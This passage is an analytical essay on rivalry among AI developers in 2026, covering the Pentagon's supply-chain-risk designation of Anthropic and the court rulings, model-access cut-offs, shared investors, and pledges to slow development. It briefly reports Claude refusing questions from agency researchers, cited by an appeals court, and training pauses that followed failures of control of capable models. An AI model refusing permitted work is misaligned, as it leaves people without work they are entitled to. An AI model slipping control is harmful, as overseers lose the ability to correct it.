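The companies' interests also conflict less with those of Chinese developers than the dispute suggests. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. An American company that sells a coding tool may benefit from a cheap Chinese model, even one distilled from Claude.

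### How the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began

Competing developers can unite against a common opponent, but a powerful customer may be able to play them off against one another. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

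Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He also pointed out that Hegseth treated Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another provider.

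On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

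### What the other developers did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected the same two limits Anthropic wanted. But the agreement also allowed all lawful uses, so the limits seem to have depended largely on what law and policy already prohibited. OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work earlier that week, and Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic.

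OpenAI gained a contract while publicly opposing the punishment of its competitor Anthropic. Altman called the designation a mistake and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had accepted. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI could gain from replacing Anthropic and still fear that the government might later use the same power against it.

Support for Anthropic in court came more from competitors' employees than from the competitors themselves. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief by OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations, some of whose members compete with Anthropic, also filed a brief, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers. Microsoft, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access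 to Claude, supported Anthropic in the California case.

The Pentagon needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms, so it did not have to create a rivalry or offer anyone a special reward. In much the same way, a seller can exclude a newcomer who needs two buyers by signing one of them. If all four developers had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept those limits, use older or weaker models, or try to compel the developers. But competition law might have stopped the four from agreeing to refuse the Pentagon's terms. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The developers would have been asking for safeguards instead of money, but they could not have been sure a court would treat them differently.

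The rivalry gave the Pentagon a replacement for Anthropic, but it did not make Anthropic give in, and the replacement was incomplete. A customer has less power over a developer whose competitors cannot match its best model. The California court found that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and that by August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

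Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. It told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, so much of the threat came from the designation's effect on other customers. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, the most any company has raised this way. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

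### The present legal position

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. It won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Washington appeals court distinguished the California decision without rejecting it, because the two laws define the term differently.

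| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main reason for the designation, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Decision | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
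| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The dissenting judge in Washington thought that the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed, and cited a time when Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at another agency. The California court had noted that, in the same episode, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

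Defence contractors must act on the restriction on Claude when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the restriction covers work performed as part of a government contract, so contractors do not have to remove Claude from everything they do. Whether it extends to administrative work will depend on the case. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably rehear the case.

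The Pentagon's supporters argue that it cannot rely on a supplier that may object during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks the military needs certainty about lawful uses of the technology its missions depend on. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude too. The broad ban of February went even further.

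The decision in Washington could change how other developers negotiate. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that developers would be reluctant to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, the government would no longer need to find a willing competitor each time, because developers would concede before it threatened them.

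### Cutting off a competitor

Developers also compete by cutting off access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power.

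OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through the next month, reportedly in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology might have extended to Windsurf's, so Anthropic's cut-off probably wasn't the only cause. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and a smaller company, Cognition, bought the rest. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access, which suggests that it had cut Windsurf off more because OpenAI might own it than because computing power was short.

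OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said on 28 August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor and its customers about eleven weeks to prepare, far longer than Windsurf had.

A developer that stops supplying its models to a tool loses those sales but may win some of the tool's users directly. Suppose OpenAI earns 10 from selling its models through Cursor and would earn twice as much from each user who moved to its own coding product. It would break even on a cut-off if half of the users moved. If a competitor then buys Cursor, and supplying it costs OpenAI 3 because the competitor learns how people use OpenAI's models, OpenAI earns only 7 by continuing. It now gains from a cut-off if more than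 35% of the users move. A purchase can therefore lead to a cut-off even if the tool and its users have not changed.

Such cut-offs can help Chinese developers. Cursor had acknowledged in March 2026 that it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company whose tool may lose access to American models at short notice has more reason to build on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. American developers would then weaken each other and give their Chinese competitors more users, which is the opposite of what they are trying to do by sharing information about distillation.

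### Shared suppliers and investors

Each of the four companies in the table makes its own models and also has a stake in at least two competing developers or their parent companies.

| Company | Has invested in | Supplies to developers | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cloud computing, its own chips | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic, SpaceX | Cloud computing, its own chips | Gemini |
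| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | Cloud computing | MAI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Chips | Nemotron |

An investor with stakes in two competing developers gains less when one takes business from the other than it would if it held shares only in the winner. If it owns 20% of one developer and 5% of another, and the first takes $10 million in profit from the second, the investor gains $2 million and loses $500,000. With equal stakes, it would gain nothing. A price war that cost each developer $10 million would cost the investor $2.5 million. Shared investors therefore have some reason to want milder competition, but a minority shareholder usually can't tell a developer what to charge or when to release a model.

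A supplier has a more immediate kind of power, which depends on how quickly the developer could replace it. Suppose a developer could find a fifth of its computing power elsewhere within a few months. If it lost a supplier that provided half of its computing power, it would still be 30% short after those months. With five equal suppliers, losing one would leave almost no shortfall by then. Anthropic has moved toward using several suppliers. It rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has announced a deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

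The SpaceX deal may also reflect private rivalry. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, helped found OpenAI and later sued it. Renting computing power to Anthropic earns SpaceX money and strengthens OpenAI's main competitor, although the rent alone would be enough to explain the deal.

Nvidia has power over more developers than any single cloud company because several cloud companies buy its chips. It could favour one developer when chips are scarce, but that would give the others more reason to use Google's or Amazon's chips, as Anthropic already does, and would risk the value of Nvidia's own investments.

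Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a government could turn shared suppliers against a developer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia do business with the American military. If Hegseth's original ban on any business with Anthropic had taken full effect, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a company they had invested in and supplied. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence. Their investments gave them a reason to do so, but the letter's narrower wording made it much easier.

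Investment does not guarantee loyalty either. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government about the flaw in Fable 5. After the June order, Amazon's cloud division said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Investment and supply ties have not made the rivals act together. A government that could direct two or three cloud companies would have power over nearly every leading American developer.

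### Pledges to slow down

Sharing information about distillation protects the developers' lead and has little downside for them, while slowing down means giving up some of that lead. Employees of AI developers called for restraint in a letter in July 2026, but they could not commit their employers to it.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but did not promise anything specific.

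Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden advances undermine restraint, so outside evaluators could make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep, although evaluation alone does not delay any developer. But the evaluators would have to tell other companies or the public something about what they saw, and developers will want to keep their methods secret.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the second step. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. He argues that companies can be careful without an agreement. Meta is also behind the leaders, and a common slowdown might keep it behind for longer. Anthropic had one of the strongest models when Amodei made his proposal, and might keep its position if everyone slowed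 equally. These interests do not fully explain who supported the idea, since Musk supported it even though his company was also behind.

By late November, the clearest acts of restraint were individual companies' decisions about their own models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. After another incident in September, it paused most of the remaining work in which its most capable models used tools, and then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses followed failures of security or control, and each company decided for itself when to resume. No agreement among developers to limit the pace of development had become public.

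Releases did not visibly slow either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and by November both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the Intelligence Index. Developers had probably trained some of these models before September, so the pledges may still have had an effect.

A developer can pause briefly without an agreement and not fall far behind. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind a competitor that continues. Few companies would accept falling six months behind unless their competitors stopped too. The July bill would make an agreement to pause together legally safer, but only for companies that want one and only for delays meant to address the risks the bill lists.

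American developers would also have to consider Chinese ones. If the Americans are six and a half months ahead and all slow to half speed, Chinese developers that keep their present pace would catch up in 13 months. ChinaTalk's larger estimate suggests that preventing distillation might increase the lead to 13 and a half months, in which case the Americans could stay at half speed for 27 months before being caught. Cooperation against distillation could therefore give American developers time to be careful, but they could also use a longer lead to raise prices or train the next model sooner.
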